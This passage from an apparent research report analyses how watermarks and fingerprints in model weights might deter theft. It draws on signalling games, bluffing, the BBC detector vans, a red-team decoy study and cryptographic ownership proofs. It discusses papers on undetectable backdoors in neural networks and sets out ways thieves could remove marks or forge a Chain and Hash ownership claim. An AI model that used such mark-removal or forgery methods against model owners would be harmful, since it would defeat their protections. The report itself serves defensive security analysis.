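The attacker gains from an attack, but retaliation by a strong defender harms it more than retaliation by a weak one. The defender recovers part of its loss by retaliating against an attack, but incurs a penalty if it retaliates when no attack occurred.

Welburn and colleagues prove that there is no equilibrium in which the defender always tells the truth. If the attacker believed every statement, at least one kind of defender would do better by lying. Usually a weak defender would claim to be strong, though in some cases a strong one would rather seem weak. There is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the attacker attacks at the same rate whatever the defender says.

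Under four conditions, there is also an equilibrium in which talk has some effect. In it, strong defenders always say "strong", while weak ones sometimes bluff and sometimes admit weakness. First, a weak defender's retaliation must be so mild that an attacker certain to face it would still attack. Second, the alarm must be reliable enough that a weak defender can discourage some attacks by retaliating only when it goes off. Third, strong defenders must not be too common. Fourth, the gains from correct retaliation and the penalty for mistakes must leave a weak defender equally willing to bluff and to admit weakness.

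Welburn and colleagues give one example in which talk reduces attacks and another in which it increases them. The attack rates after each statement follow from their formulas.

| | Attacks fall | Attacks rise |
|---|---|---|
| Attack rate when the attacker ignores talk | 77.2% | 26.0% |
| Attack rate after "strong" | 86.9% | 96.4% |
| Attack rate after "weak" | 40.9% | 31.1% |
| Average attack rate with talk | 71.5% | 72.9% |
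| Defender's average payoff, without and with talk | −0.360, −0.298 | −0.260, −0.249 |

In both examples, the attacker attacks more often after hearing "strong" than after hearing an admission of weakness. Holding back makes the attacker safer only if the defender has admitted weakness, because that defender retaliates only after an alarm, while one that has called itself strong retaliates whether or not the alarm goes off. In the first example, the average attack rate falls because some weak defenders admit their weakness, not because the claim of strength frightens attackers.

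In the second example, the defender is slightly better off even though attacks nearly triple. When attacks are common, the defender retaliates by mistake less often, and more of the attacks hit strong defenders, who recover the most by retaliating. A developer would have little reason to welcome this, because punishing the thief doesn't recover stolen weights.

With the numbers from the first example, the formulas also allow a babbling equilibrium in which the attacker attacks only 40.9 per cent of the time, compared with 71.5 per cent with talk. Whether talk reduces attacks therefore depends on which babbling equilibrium it replaces, and the model doesn't determine which one that would be.

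Applying any of this to marks is an inference. The hidden quality in the model is the power to retaliate, and both sides know how good the alarm is. With marks, the hidden quality is more like the alarm itself. The helpful equilibrium also fits marks badly. One of its conditions, rearranged, is

*r* + *w* × (false alarm rate / true alarm rate) > 1,

where the loss from an attack is 1, *r* is the part of it that a weak defender recovers by correct retaliation, and *w* is the penalty for a mistake. In the first example the left side is 0.65 + 0.8 × (0.45 / 0.8) = 1.1. For a developer, *r* is probably small, and good marks very rarely match an innocent model, so the left side would fall below 1 unless a false accusation were enormously costly. The proof that defenders cannot always tell the truth carries over more easily. If thieves believed every developer that claimed good marks, developers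 with poor marks would claim them too.

Welburn and colleagues built on the model in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), in which a defender faces several possible attackers. When one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others become bolder too. Baliga and colleagues cite the 2018 Winter Olympics cyberattack, in which American authorities say Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses to shift the blame. They also find that detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the newly detected attackers are hard to identify. A mark that identifies the server a copy came from, but not the thief, may have this problem, because a state that expects a rival to be the obvious suspect has less reason to fear the mark.

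### The thief's other evidence

A capable thief will look for evidence beyond the announcement, starting with past catches. Suppose the thief thinks a developer's marks have a 40 per cent chance of working. It also thinks the chance that it would have heard of a convincing catch by now is 20 per cent if the marks work and 2 per cent if they do not. Hearing of one would raise its belief that they work to 87 per cent, while hearing of none would lower it only to 35 per cent. The lack of known catches is weak evidence because few thefts may have happened, and a developer that traced one might keep quiet. The miqu leak is only weak evidence that marks work, since Mistral's chief executive mentioned a watermark without saying that it had identified anyone.

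A developer's reputation can also make its claim more credible. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk, where lying is free, and verifiable disclosure, where lying is impossible, as the ends of a continuum. A developer that would suffer badly for lying, perhaps because investors or regulators rely on its statements, falls between them. If the share of unmarked developers that falsely claim marks fell from 60 to 10 per cent in the earlier example, the same announcement would raise the thief's belief from 40 to 86 per cent. But reputation mainly supports the claim that marks exist. A developer that sincerely overrates its marks is not lying, so its reputation does little to show that they survive.

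Staff can also give secrets away, sometimes by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic mistakenly published internal source code for its programming tool Claude Code. According to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026), the leak covered about 500,000 lines of code but no model weights, and Anthropic blamed human error in packaging a release. The programmer alex000kim (2026) read the code and found a hidden measure against copying, which adds decoys to spoil the data of anyone recording the tool's traffic to train a rival model. The programmer estimated that a serious copier could find ways around it after about an hour with the code. The measure had nothing to do with marks in weights, but details of a marking scheme could leak the same way. Such a leak would prove to thieves that the marks exist and help remove them.

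### What a thief learns while stealing the weights

The thief may learn the most during the theft itself. An intruder who can copy a developer's most closely guarded files has already defeated many of its defences, and may be able to use the same access to reach the code that inserts the marks, the keys, or the staff who handle them. Smuggling out a large model can take days or months, which gives the intruder time to search.

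Deterrence therefore depends on how likely the scheme is to stay secret if a theft succeeds. Suppose a mark has a 60 per cent chance of surviving a thief who doesn't know the scheme and a 10 per cent chance against one who does. If only one in twenty of all intruders learned the scheme, the mark's chance of surviving would be 57.5 per cent. But if half of the intruders who reached the weights also found the scheme, the mark would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving a successful theft. A developer who tested the mark only against thieves who don't know the scheme would overestimate its chance of surviving.

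The thief can also steal first and decide later whether to use the copy. Take a thief who values the weights at 100, would lose 2,000 if traced, is 90 per cent sure that there is a mark, and sees a 24 per cent chance that somebody checks the copy and others act on the match. If the mark has a 35 per cent chance of surviving, stealing and using the weights brings an average loss of about 51, so a thief who had to commit in advance would not steal them. But the thief may be able to wait and see whether they can find the marking scheme. If they find it, using the copy brings an average gain of about 57. If they don't, they leave the copy unused and lose nothing. With an even chance of finding the scheme, the theft is worth about 28 on average, less whatever the break-in costs. The mark may therefore fail to prevent the theft, even if it discourages the thief from using the copy.

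The developer's best answer is to keep the marking tools and keys away from the weights. The developer has to put the weights on every server that runs the model, but it needs the keys only to insert a mark or check for one. It can do both on a few isolated machines, run by people who don't operate the servers. Brown and colleagues describe an attacker who has broken into a model server but is not a physical insider. Separating the keys from the weights could leave that attacker with marked weights and no key. Xiong and colleagues' scheme suits this arrangement because its secret encoder is never part of the model.

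Keeping the key separate from the weights is harder when each copy has its own mark. If a mark records the server and the time, as in Brown and colleagues' design, the developer has to make a new version for every server, and some machine must handle both the weights and the key each time. A thief who reaches two servers can also compare their copies to find part of the mark. If the developer keeps an unmarked master copy for further training, a thief who steals it avoids inserted marks altogether. The developer can partly address these problems by inserting a common mark in the master copy before adding the individual ones.

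The thief can't tell from outside how well the developer has separated these things, and even a thorough search may not settle it. Suppose an intruder is 90 per cent sure that a mark exists, and would find traces of the marking tools 30 per cent of the time if they existed. If it finds none, its confidence should fall only to about 86 per cent, because a search could also find nothing if the developer had been careful.

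### Why some doubt remains

A thief who strongly doubts the developer's claims may still act on them. In the earlier arithmetic on laundering, a thief who stood to lose 600 would launder the copy once it thought a mark more likely than not. With the same costs, a thief who stands to lose 2,000 should launder the copy at a belief of only about 16 per cent. A claim the thief barely believes can therefore make it pay for laundering, even if the claim doesn't prevent the theft.

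The thief also can't confirm that laundering has worked. If it leaves each mark a 10 per cent chance of surviving, and the marks survive or fail independently, the chance that at least one survives is 10 per cent with one mark, 27 per cent with three and 41 per cent with five. The thief doesn't know how many marks there are. The figures for three and five marks may be too high, since heavy retraining could damage several marks at once, but the thief can't be sure of that either.

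This worry has some theoretical support. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, described earlier, concludes that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party has to assume the risk of a hidden backdoor. A thief is in this position because it runs a model trained by the company it robbed.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deeper networks. It applies to networks whose first layer multiplies the input, a list of numbers, by a fixed table of random numbers to produce a much shorter list. The trainer chooses the table together with a secret list of whole numbers, so that adding the secret list to any input hardly changes the output. Even with all the weights and unlimited computing power, someone can barely distinguish this table from an ordinary random one. Under standard cryptographic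 assumptions, nobody without the secret can feasibly find two different inputs whose outputs match so closely. The trainer could therefore use the secret as proof of ownership, which takes only two queries to check.

The construction needs whole-number inputs and strict limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink differences, so it does not apply directly to today's large language models. The theorem also covers only attempts to find the pattern or forge a proof, and does not guarantee that the pattern will survive if a thief replaces or retrains the first layer.

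A thief might also try the method in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, which can neutralise some backdoors without finding them. The paper illustrates it with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. Each question looks random, so it will probably miss the faulty inputs, and repeating the process and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. Nobody has shown that this works for writing or programming, and querying the model this way would leave any marks in the weights untouched.

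The remaining doubt matters most to a thief who wants to use the model openly. A state service that keeps its copy private has little to fear, but it may have planned to pass the weights to the country's companies. Those companies' customers could query the model, and any customer might be working for the developer.

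## Deliberate ambiguity and bluff

A developer might try to deter thieves by bluffing, since thieves who cannot check its claims cannot easily catch it lying. It could claim to have marks that it lacks, or claim that its marks are more durable than they are. Under deliberate ambiguity, the developer neither confirms nor denies that its models carry marks, or does not say how good the marks are.

### Telling the two apart

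Unlike silence, deliberate ambiguity gives a thief a reason to think about marks. A developer is bluffing if its claim about marks is false, but not if the claim is true and it withholds only the details.

| What the developer says | What is true | What this amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and nobody asks | It marks its models | Silent marking |
| "We don't comment on security measures" | It may or may not mark them | Deliberate ambiguity |
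| "Our models may be marked" | Some are | Deliberate ambiguity about which ones |
| "Our models may be marked" | None are, and it knows this | Bluff |
| "Our models are marked" | They all are | Announced-but-undisclosed marking |
| "Our marks survive any tampering" | They survive only fine-tuning | Bluff about survival |

Declining to comment is ambiguous only if the developer would decline whether or not it had marks. If it denied marking its models last year, when it had no marks, declining to comment this year suggests that it now has them. The fourth case is the hardest to classify, because a claim that something "may" be so is almost always true, but the developer knows the answer and chose the word to make thieves believe something false. The last case is a bluff only if the developer knows that its marks are weaker than it claims.

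### How much bluff belief can bear

Suppose 30 per cent of models carry durable marks, meaning marks that would survive whatever the thief does. A thief leaves a model alone if they are at least 60 per cent sure that it has a durable mark. That threshold fits a thief who stands to lose about seven times what they would gain, assuming the same 24 per cent chance as earlier that somebody checks the copy and others act on the match.

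If a developer claims durable marks for every model that has them, and for a fraction *q* of the models that don't, Bayes's rule gives the thief's belief after hearing the claim. The developer can bluff until that belief falls to 60 per cent:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × *q*) = 0.6, so *q* = 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

The claim then covers the 30 per cent of models that have durable marks and another 20 per cent that don't. Six claims in ten are true, which is just enough to deter this thief. Honest claims would protect only 30 per cent of models. The thief can safely steal the remaining 50 per cent, because the lack of a claim shows that those models have no durable marks.

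The scheme works only if something binds the developer to its rule. Once thieves believe the claim that a model is marked, an unbound developer can protect its unmarked models by making the same claim for all of them. Thieves can foresee this, so their belief that a given model is marked stays at 30 per cent and the claim deters nobody. An unbound developer therefore does worse than one that thieves know to be honest.

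This reasoning comes from a theory called Bayesian persuasion, which *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) credits to Kamenica and Gentzkow. In this theory, one side has information and the other side acts. The informed side commits in advance to a rule for what it will say in each situation, and the other side knows the rule. This commitment distinguishes persuasion from cheap talk.

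If a share *μ* of models have durable marks, and a thief is deterred only by a probability of at least *t* that a model has one, then the claim that a model has such a mark can protect at most *μ*/*t* of all models.

| Models with durable marks | Belief needed to deter | Unmarked models it can bluff about | Models protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 7% | 17% |
| 30% | 60% | 29% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 67% | 83% |
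| 30% | 90% | 5% | 33% |

Bluffing can therefore extend the deterrence that real marks provide, but it cannot replace them. A developer with few durable marks can sustain only a few bluffs, and bluffs add little against a thief who is deterred only when nearly certain that a mark is durable. On the same assumptions, a thief who stands to lose less than about 4.2 times the gain will steal even when certain that the mark is durable, so no claim about marks will deter them.

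### A ranger, a poacher and two rhinos

Rabinovich and colleagues combine persuasion with the problem of where to post guards. In their example, two rhinos graze in separate pastures each day, either both in the lowlands or both in the mountains. The ranger knows which two pastures they are in and can guard one. A poacher gains 2 by finding an unguarded rhino, loses 1 if caught with a guarded one, loses 0.5 on a wasted trip and gets nothing by staying home.

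Their payoffs show how much a little honesty from the ranger can achieve. Suppose the rhinos choose the low-lands on 51 per cent of days. If the ranger says nothing and guards one of the two rhinos at random, a poacher who always goes to the low-lands gains 0.01 a day on average. That small gain is enough to make the poacher go, and the poacher kills a rhino on about 25 per cent of days.

Now suppose that the ranger admits where the rhinos are on 2 per cent of days, all of them low-land days. On the remaining days, the rhinos are equally likely to be in the low-lands or the mountains, so the poacher's average gain from a trip is zero. Admitting the location on a few days therefore makes the ranger's silence a stronger deterrent on all the others. If that is enough to keep the poacher at home on those days, rhinos die on only 1 per cent of days.

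A developer could do something similar by not claiming to have marked its least valuable models. Thieves would learn that those models were safe to steal, and would take the claims about the better ones more seriously. The gain would shrink if a thief who wanted any good model took an unprotected one.

Rabinovich and colleagues also prove that such messages are useless in a zero-sum game, where everything one side loses the other side gains. Weight theft is not zero-sum, because a developer that catches a thief does not get its secret back. In the example with 30 per cent durable marks, the thief's average gain is the same whether the developer makes no claims and they steal every model, or it makes claims about half the models and they steal only the other half. The developer is much better off in the second case because it suffers half as many thefts.

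### What could hold a developer to its rule

The ranger's rule is credible because the sanctuary logs everything the ranger says and does, and the poacher can check the logs later. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the defender's whole signalling rule. This objection applies strongly to model weights, since no developer publishes how often it would lie about its marks, and doing so would cause trouble with its customers.

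A developer could get the same effect without lying, by being deliberately ambiguous. It could publish a list of half its models and say truthfully that 60 per cent of those listed carry durable marks. A thief would still see a 60 per cent chance that any listed model carried a durable mark, and an auditor could confirm the share without revealing which models were marked. The weak point is the claim of durability, because a developer may not know whether its marks would survive a skilled thief.

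Guo and colleagues study a different use of ambiguity, in which the defender hides strength instead of exaggerating it. In their example, a police station has one or two patrol units, with equal probability, and must protect three districts. A criminal who avoids the police gains 12 in either of the two rich districts and 2 in the poor one. If the police reveal that they have two units, they must spread them over all three districts and lose 1.5 on average. If they hide one unit, the criminal thinks there may be only one and tries a rich district, but the two units guard both rich districts, so the police lose nothing.

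Hiding the unit is better here because the game is zero-sum. When Guo and colleagues made catching a criminal in the poor district worth 8 to the police, without changing what the criminal lost, disclosing the unit became the better policy. Putting several marks in a model and letting thieves suspect only one is the equivalent of hiding a unit. This may help catch a thief who removes only the mark they expected, but it does less to prevent the theft.

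*Reasons for Secrecy and Deception in Homeland‐Security Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2010) brings together earlier work on why a defender might hide or misstate its defences. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) gives conditions for policies of truth (announcing the real defence), secrecy (announcing nothing) and deception (announcing a different defence).

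- Truth is best if the attacker already knows everything relevant about the defender, such as what its assets are worth and how well its defences work, and if telling the truth costs no more than hiding it.
- Secrecy or deception can be better if the defender knows such things and the attacker doesn't. A defender may then want to pass for one that is less worth attacking, or to set itself apart from a more tempting one.
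- If the attacker sees each period's real defences before the next period begins, secrecy or deception can pay in only one period, because the attacker then knows what kind of defender it faces. If past defences stay hidden, either can last longer.

Zhuang and colleagues use numerical examples with only two types of defender, so they show that secrecy and deception can benefit a defender, but not how often they do. The second condition fits developers, because they know more about their marks than thieves do. The third should concern a developer that plans to publish its old schemes once its models are obsolete, because publication would expose any past bluffs.

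### Television detector vans

British households need a licence to watch live television, and the licence fees go to the BBC. The BBC has long said that it has vans that can detect unlicensed viewing. TV Licensing, which collects the fees, confirms in *Administering the licence fee* that the vans exist but withholds how many there are, how often they go out, how they work and how effective they are. The BBC does not patent the equipment, because a patent would make its workings public. The BBC thus announces the measure but keeps the details secret, and is deliberately ambiguous about how likely anyone is to encounter it.

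Members of the public have repeatedly used freedom of information law to ask about the BBC's TV detector vans. In May 2008 the Information Commissioner's Office, in *BBC* (2008), allowed the BBC to withhold information on the vans' use and effectiveness. In October it made the same decision about the number of detection devices, how often the BBC deployed them and their technical specifications. According to The Register's *BBC's TV detector vans to remain a state secret*, the BBC had argued that answering would damage the public's perception of how well the vans worked. The Commissioner agreed that some people would stop paying the licence fee without the deterrent.

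Brian Bowditch asked the BBC whether it tried to detect unlicensed viewing over the internet at all, and the BBC refused to say. The First-tier Tribunal (2012) unanimously upheld the refusal, observing that in preventing crime "uncertainty itself encourages compliance". The Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2013) let the BBC withhold how many working vans it had and how many search warrants it had obtained. The notice relied partly on an earlier tribunal ruling that the number of warrants would help potential evaders estimate their chance of being caught.

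The BBC has never had to show in court that its detector vans work. TV Licensing states that it "has not, to date, used detection evidence in Court", on a page that includes figures for 2023/24. It uses the evidence to apply for search warrants, then relies in court on what the search finds. The BBC at first refused to say whether it had used detection evidence in court, but answered after an internal review. *BBC Confirm Detector Vans Never Used in Court* (2011), a post on TV Licensing Blog, which campaigns against the licensing system, published the answer.

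Still, the vans are not a pure bluff. The National Audit Office's *British Broadcasting Corporation* (2016) reported that BBC staff had demonstrated detection to its auditors in controlled conditions. The auditors were confident that the vans could detect viewing on a range of devices other than television sets. *TV Detector Vans*, a forum post, reproduces the purported text of a 2013 warrant application, which describes a device that collects a television's light through a window and gives a percentage confidence that somebody is watching a broadcast.

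How much the vans deter evasion is unknown. The Commissioner and the tribunal had to decide whether disclosure was likely to do harm, and they relied partly on confidential evidence from the BBC. TV Licensing says it has no information comparing the vans with its other methods. It seems to enforce the licence mainly through letters and visits. The BBC prosecuted 175,555 people in 2015–16, and in all 20 cases of online viewing that the National Audit Office examined, the householder had admitted to watching. The National Audit Office put evasion at between 5 and 6 per cent, whereas TV Licensing's estimate for 2023/24 is 11.3 per cent. Evasion rose despite the secrecy about the vans, although it might have risen further without that secrecy.

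The case also shows how ambiguity diminishes over time. The 2016 audit largely answered the question that the BBC had refused to answer in 2012. Also in 2016, after press reports about new ways of catching people who watched online, the BBC declined to discuss how its detection worked. But media.info's *Checking you've paid for your TV licence* records that it denied one suggested method, and every such denial leaves fewer possibilities. The campaigning blog also reported that the BBC had accidentally released its detection figures for 2015, and that they showed very little use of the equipment.

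Even without a leak, a sceptic can reason that a defender with impressive numbers would publish them, so a developer that refuses to say how many of its models carry marks invites the suspicion that few do. The BBC can tolerate similar suspicion about its detection equipment because most of the millions of households it addresses have little to gain from evasion and no wish to study the equipment. A state planning to steal a valuable model has a strong reason to study the developer's claim.

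### Telling attackers that there may be a trick

The closest experiment on skilled attackers is the Tularosa Study, which tested decoy computers. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results for 123 professional red-teamers, whom organisations hire to find weaknesses in their networks by attacking them. Each spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated network of 50 computers. For about half the participants, the network also had 50 decoys, which looked like real machines when scanned but which nobody could break into. Some participants also read a warning that there might be deception on the network, which was true for one group and false for another.

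The table shows the average number of successful exploits, or break-in methods, that participants in each group reported. It also shows each group's average number of alerts from attempts to use EternalBlue, a well-known exploit, against the real machines.

| Group | People | Successful exploits reported | EternalBlue alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, not told | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, told | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
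| Decoys, not told | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys, told | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

Participants who faced decoys reported significantly fewer successes than those who didn't (*p* = 0.011, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 90). The false warning alone had no statistically significant effect. Participants varied so much that the drop from 8.4 to 4.8 could be chance, and the EternalBlue alerts hardly changed. The paper's combined average of 1.4 for the two groups with decoys is lower than the average of either group, so that figure is wrong or comes from different data.

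Real decoys still worked when participants were warned about them. Participants who knew deception was possible aimed their main attack tool at twice as many decoys as those who didn't (3.4 against 1.7). They also set off their first decoy alarm after 12 minutes instead of 21, apparently because they were looking for the deception. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys combined with a warning hampered attackers the most. This finding supports telling thieves that a real measure exists without describing it, but gives little support to bluffing.

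Participants' written comments are more encouraging for a bluffer. One who had received the false warning reported that the network was full of deception and had wasted most of their day. Another, who did face decoys, identified some correctly but also mistook several real machines for fakes. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect that the false warning would have worked better on a real network, where old faults and careless users create more oddities that an attacker could blame on deception. If so, a bluff about marks might work fairly well, since a large language model has many quirks that a nervous thief could mistake for a mark.

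These results measure progress during an attack. The participants were at work, had been told to attack, and faced no punishment, so the results help show whether a claim about marks would make a thief waste time on laundering, but hardly show whether it would prevent the theft. The analysis also covered many measures and left out most comparisons that showed no effect, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

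### Iraq's weapons before 2003

States have bluffed with far more at stake. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq said it had done so, but it obstructed inspectors for years and left many governments convinced it was hiding something. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded in its 2004 report that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stocks in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to keep suspecting he still had such weapons.

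Iraq denied having weapons of mass destruction, but its conduct left room for doubt. Iran did not attack, though nobody can say whether fear of these weapons was the reason. The United States and its allies invaded, giving the weapons as their main justification, and ended Saddam's rule. He could not keep Iran in doubt while reassuring Washington, because both were watching the same behaviour. Some of his own generals believed Iraq had the weapons until he told them otherwise a few months before the invasion.

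A developer's bluff would reach customers and governments as well as thieves. Some customers will not want a model with hidden features, and a developer that has hinted at marks for years will find it hard to convince them that their copy has none. Governments will see the same hints and may plan to rely on an ability to trace stolen models that the developer does not have.

### When a bluff comes out

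An exposed bluff does the most harm to developers whose claims are true. In the example where 30 per cent of models carry durable marks, bluffing protects another 20 per cent but puts the protection of the honest 30 per cent at risk. Suppose that after one exposed bluff, thieves conclude that half of all unmarked models carry false claims, instead of 29 per cent. The probability they assign to any claim being true then falls from 60 to 46 per cent, which is too low to deter them. If they apply this suspicion to the whole industry, honest developers lose their protection too.

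Whether a bluff is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to be exposed. In a hypothetical ten-year comparison of two developers, thieves know that one is honest, and its claims protect 30 per cent of its models every year. The other bluffs, and its claims protect 50 per cent of its models until the end of the year in which it is exposed, and none after that. The bluffer protects more on average over the ten years only if its chance of exposure is below about 12 per cent a year.

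Staff alone could push the risk above that. If 20 people know that a mark does not exist, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing this in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so that year is 18 per cent. With ten people it is just under 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but a developer would struggle to limit the secret to a few people, because the engineers who prepare models for release would notice that nobody was marking them.

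A bluff is also weakest against employees, who are otherwise among the people marks are most likely to deter. An employee with access to the weights is well placed to find out that the warning is false.

A bluff may harm the developer's partners more than it harms thieves. A cloud company that hosts a model might spend less on guarding it if it believed that any stolen copy would be traced to the thief. A regulator might accept marks instead of stricter limits on access to the weights. In both cases the bluff makes theft easier, and the developer may also break the law by misleading people who relied on its statements.

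Ambiguity avoids much of this, because a developer can be vague in public and truthful in private. The BBC refused to tell the public how many vans it had, but it demonstrated them to auditors, and independent commissioners inspected its use of surveillance powers. A bluffing developer cannot open its records to auditors without ending the bluff or asking them to take part in it.

### Why bluff when marking is cheap

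Marking a model takes so few resources that a developer has little reason to lie about having done so. Intrinsic fingerprints don't need to be inserted, so nearly every developer could truthfully say that its models have features that might let it recognise a copy.

A developer may still have reasons to bluff. It cannot add a watermark to copies it has already distributed, so it may be tempted to claim that older models carry one. It may fear that a watermark will harm the model, or its press office may announce a plan that the engineers never carry out. Giving every server's copy its own mark takes more organisation than marking the model once, so it is more tempting to bluff about tracing individual copies than about having marks at all.

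A developer will be most tempted to exaggerate how well its marks survive in stolen copies, because survival is harder to achieve than to claim, but thieves already discount such claims heavily. They can also doubt bluffs about later steps, such as how actively the developer searches for copies or how readily it will prosecute, and a few unpunished leaks can publicly disprove those bluffs.

A safer way for a developer to keep thieves guessing than bluffing about marks that don't exist is to mark every model in several ways and be vague about how many marks there are and what modifications they survive. The developer then has nothing to hide from its auditors, and a leak would reveal only details of the marks, not that the models were unmarked.

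## Proving that a mark works without revealing it

A developer with good marks can offer thieves better evidence than its word that the marks work. The most direct way is to show people the key and let them try it, but this also lets thieves learn what to remove. Cryptographers, auditors and courts have ways to show some of the evidence and hide the rest. Most of these methods are better at showing that a mark exists, or that a match is genuine, than at showing that the mark would survive a skilled thief's attempts to remove it.

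### Fixing the key in advance

A developer can commit to a key without showing it. The developer appends a long random number to the key, runs both through a hash function that nobody can feasibly reverse, and publishes the result with a date. If the developer later reveals the key and the random number, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the key hasn't changed since that date.

The date of a key matters because a claimant who chooses one after seeing a model's answers can make it fit almost any model. Suppose a model answers A, B, B, A to four questions. The claimant can declare that A stands for 1 in the first question and 0 in the last, and assign the other answers in the same way to spell any message they like. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), which proposes a mark read from a model's answers, therefore has the owner register a hash of the message and key with a trusted timestamping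 service before releasing the model. Xiong and colleagues point out a similar weakness in fingerprints that owners extract after training, because anybody with access to the model can extract similar features and claim to own it.

The possibility of false claims weakens deterrence even if no developer intends to make one. If a dishonest accuser can get a match from a model that wasn't stolen, a thief can plausibly dismiss a real match, and other people have less reason to act on it.

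### Chain and Hash

The best worked example of binding a key in advance comes from Microsoft. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, use a hash to decide which secret prompt gets which reply:

1. The owner writes ten questions, either strings of random tokens or sensible questions that customers would rarely ask.
2. The owner lists 256 short replies, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
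3. For each question, the owner hashes that question together with all ten questions and the whole list of replies. The last byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255, picks the reply.
4. The owner trains the model until it gives each chosen reply at least 90 per cent of the time, even when told to talk like a pirate or begin every answer with a set phrase.
5. To claim a suspect model, the owner reveals the questions, the list and the hash function. Anyone can then work out the expected replies and put the questions to the model. Two correct replies out of ten are enough.

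Unmarked models gave an expected reply less than once in 1,000 tries. At that rate, the chance that an unmarked model gives two or more expected replies out of ten is about 1 in 22,000. Requiring only two matches also helps the owner when a mark is damaged. When the researchers had another model paraphrase every answer, only two of the ten replies still matched, which just met the threshold.

But the low threshold also helps a forger, who needs only two matching replies. Russinovich and colleagues argue that nobody could forge a fingerprint by guessing, because the chance is 1 in 256¹⁰, but that is the chance of matching all ten. A forger could find ten questions that an innocent model already answers with phrases from the list, then keep reordering the list and recomputing the hashes. Each new order has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of producing two matches, so an ordinary laptop would soon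 find one that works. This attack is inferred from the published rule, and the researchers did not test it. If all ten replies had to match, a forger would need about 2⁸⁰ attempts, but the true owner would then fail to recognise the paraphrased copy.

Registering the questions and the list before the suspect model exists prevents this kind of search, because the forger has no model to fit them to. But *FIT-Print* (2025) shows that a dishonest developer can still design test inputs that work on other people's models too, register them, and later claim a model that somebody trained independently. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu and Zhang (2023) report that such attacks always succeeded against the general type of scheme they studied, including on Amazon's Rekognition image service. With Chain and Hash, a forger might choose questions to which nearly every model replies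 "Sure". A judge could expose this by asking several unrelated models the same questions.

A thief might also add its own fingerprint and claim to be the owner. Russinovich and colleagues settle such disputes by checking the earliest public version of the model, which won't contain the thief's fingerprint. The true owner can also find its own fingerprint in the thief's version. A developer that never releases its weights would have no public version to check, so it would need some other dated record of them, such as a hash.

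None of this is evidence that the mark survives. The owner computes the hash from the questions and replies, so it stays the same even if a thief erases the replies from the model or the developer never trained them in. A bluffer could publish a hash of random digits, and nobody could tell it from a real one. Opening the commitment shows that the key was real, but a thief can then train out those ten replies or block them. Nasery and colleagues evaded Chain and Hash in most checks without knowing the questions.

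### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets you convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have found a small figure in a picture of a crowd and want to prove it to a friend without revealing where it is. You cut a hole the size of the figure in a sheet of card many times larger than the picture, then slide the picture behind the card until the figure shows through. Your friend sees the figure but can't tell which part of the picture is behind the hole. They still have to be sure that you used the right picture. Mathematical versions replace the card with calculations that the friend can check.

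An owner can prove that a model carries their mark without revealing the key used to find it. In *ZKROWNN*, Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues (2023) describe their system as the first complete one for doing this with neural networks. The suspect model and the marking scheme are public, but the owner keeps secret the test inputs, the marked layer, the watermark and a table of numbers used to decode it. The proof covers every step of the check: running the model on the secret inputs as far as the marked layer, averaging the numbers that layer produces, multiplying the averages by the secret table, rounding the results to bits, and comparing those bits with the watermark.

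The tests used two small image classifiers with a 32-bit mark. The owner needed 11 seconds to make the proof for the first and 45 seconds for the second. Each proof was 128 bytes long, and checking it took 1 millisecond for the first and 29 milliseconds for the second. The owner makes the proof once, and anyone with a checking key can verify it.

Sheybani and colleagues assume that the owner follows the rules, which is a strong assumption in a dispute over theft. Their proof shows that the owner knows a key that extracts the watermark from the model, but a dishonest claimant could usually adjust the secret table to calculate such a key for a model that was not stolen. A developer with no watermark could do the same with its own finished model. The proof must therefore use a key that the developer committed to before it could have fitted the key to the model. As one safeguard, the developer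 could combine the committed secret with a random number that a public body draws later, and insert the mark only after the draw.

A public proof, unlike a public detector, doesn't let thieves test their own altered copies. *DHMark* (2026), on watermarks for text, sets the goal of letting outsiders verify the evidence while keeping control over who can create it. The recent work closest to this goal deals with text and code, not marks in stolen weights. *PVMark* (2025) proves that the holder of a secret key checked a text correctly, and *Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) does something similar for code written by a model. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) outlines a proof for an intrinsic fingerprint, taken from how a model's internal numbers differ between harmful and harmless prompts, but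 does not build it.

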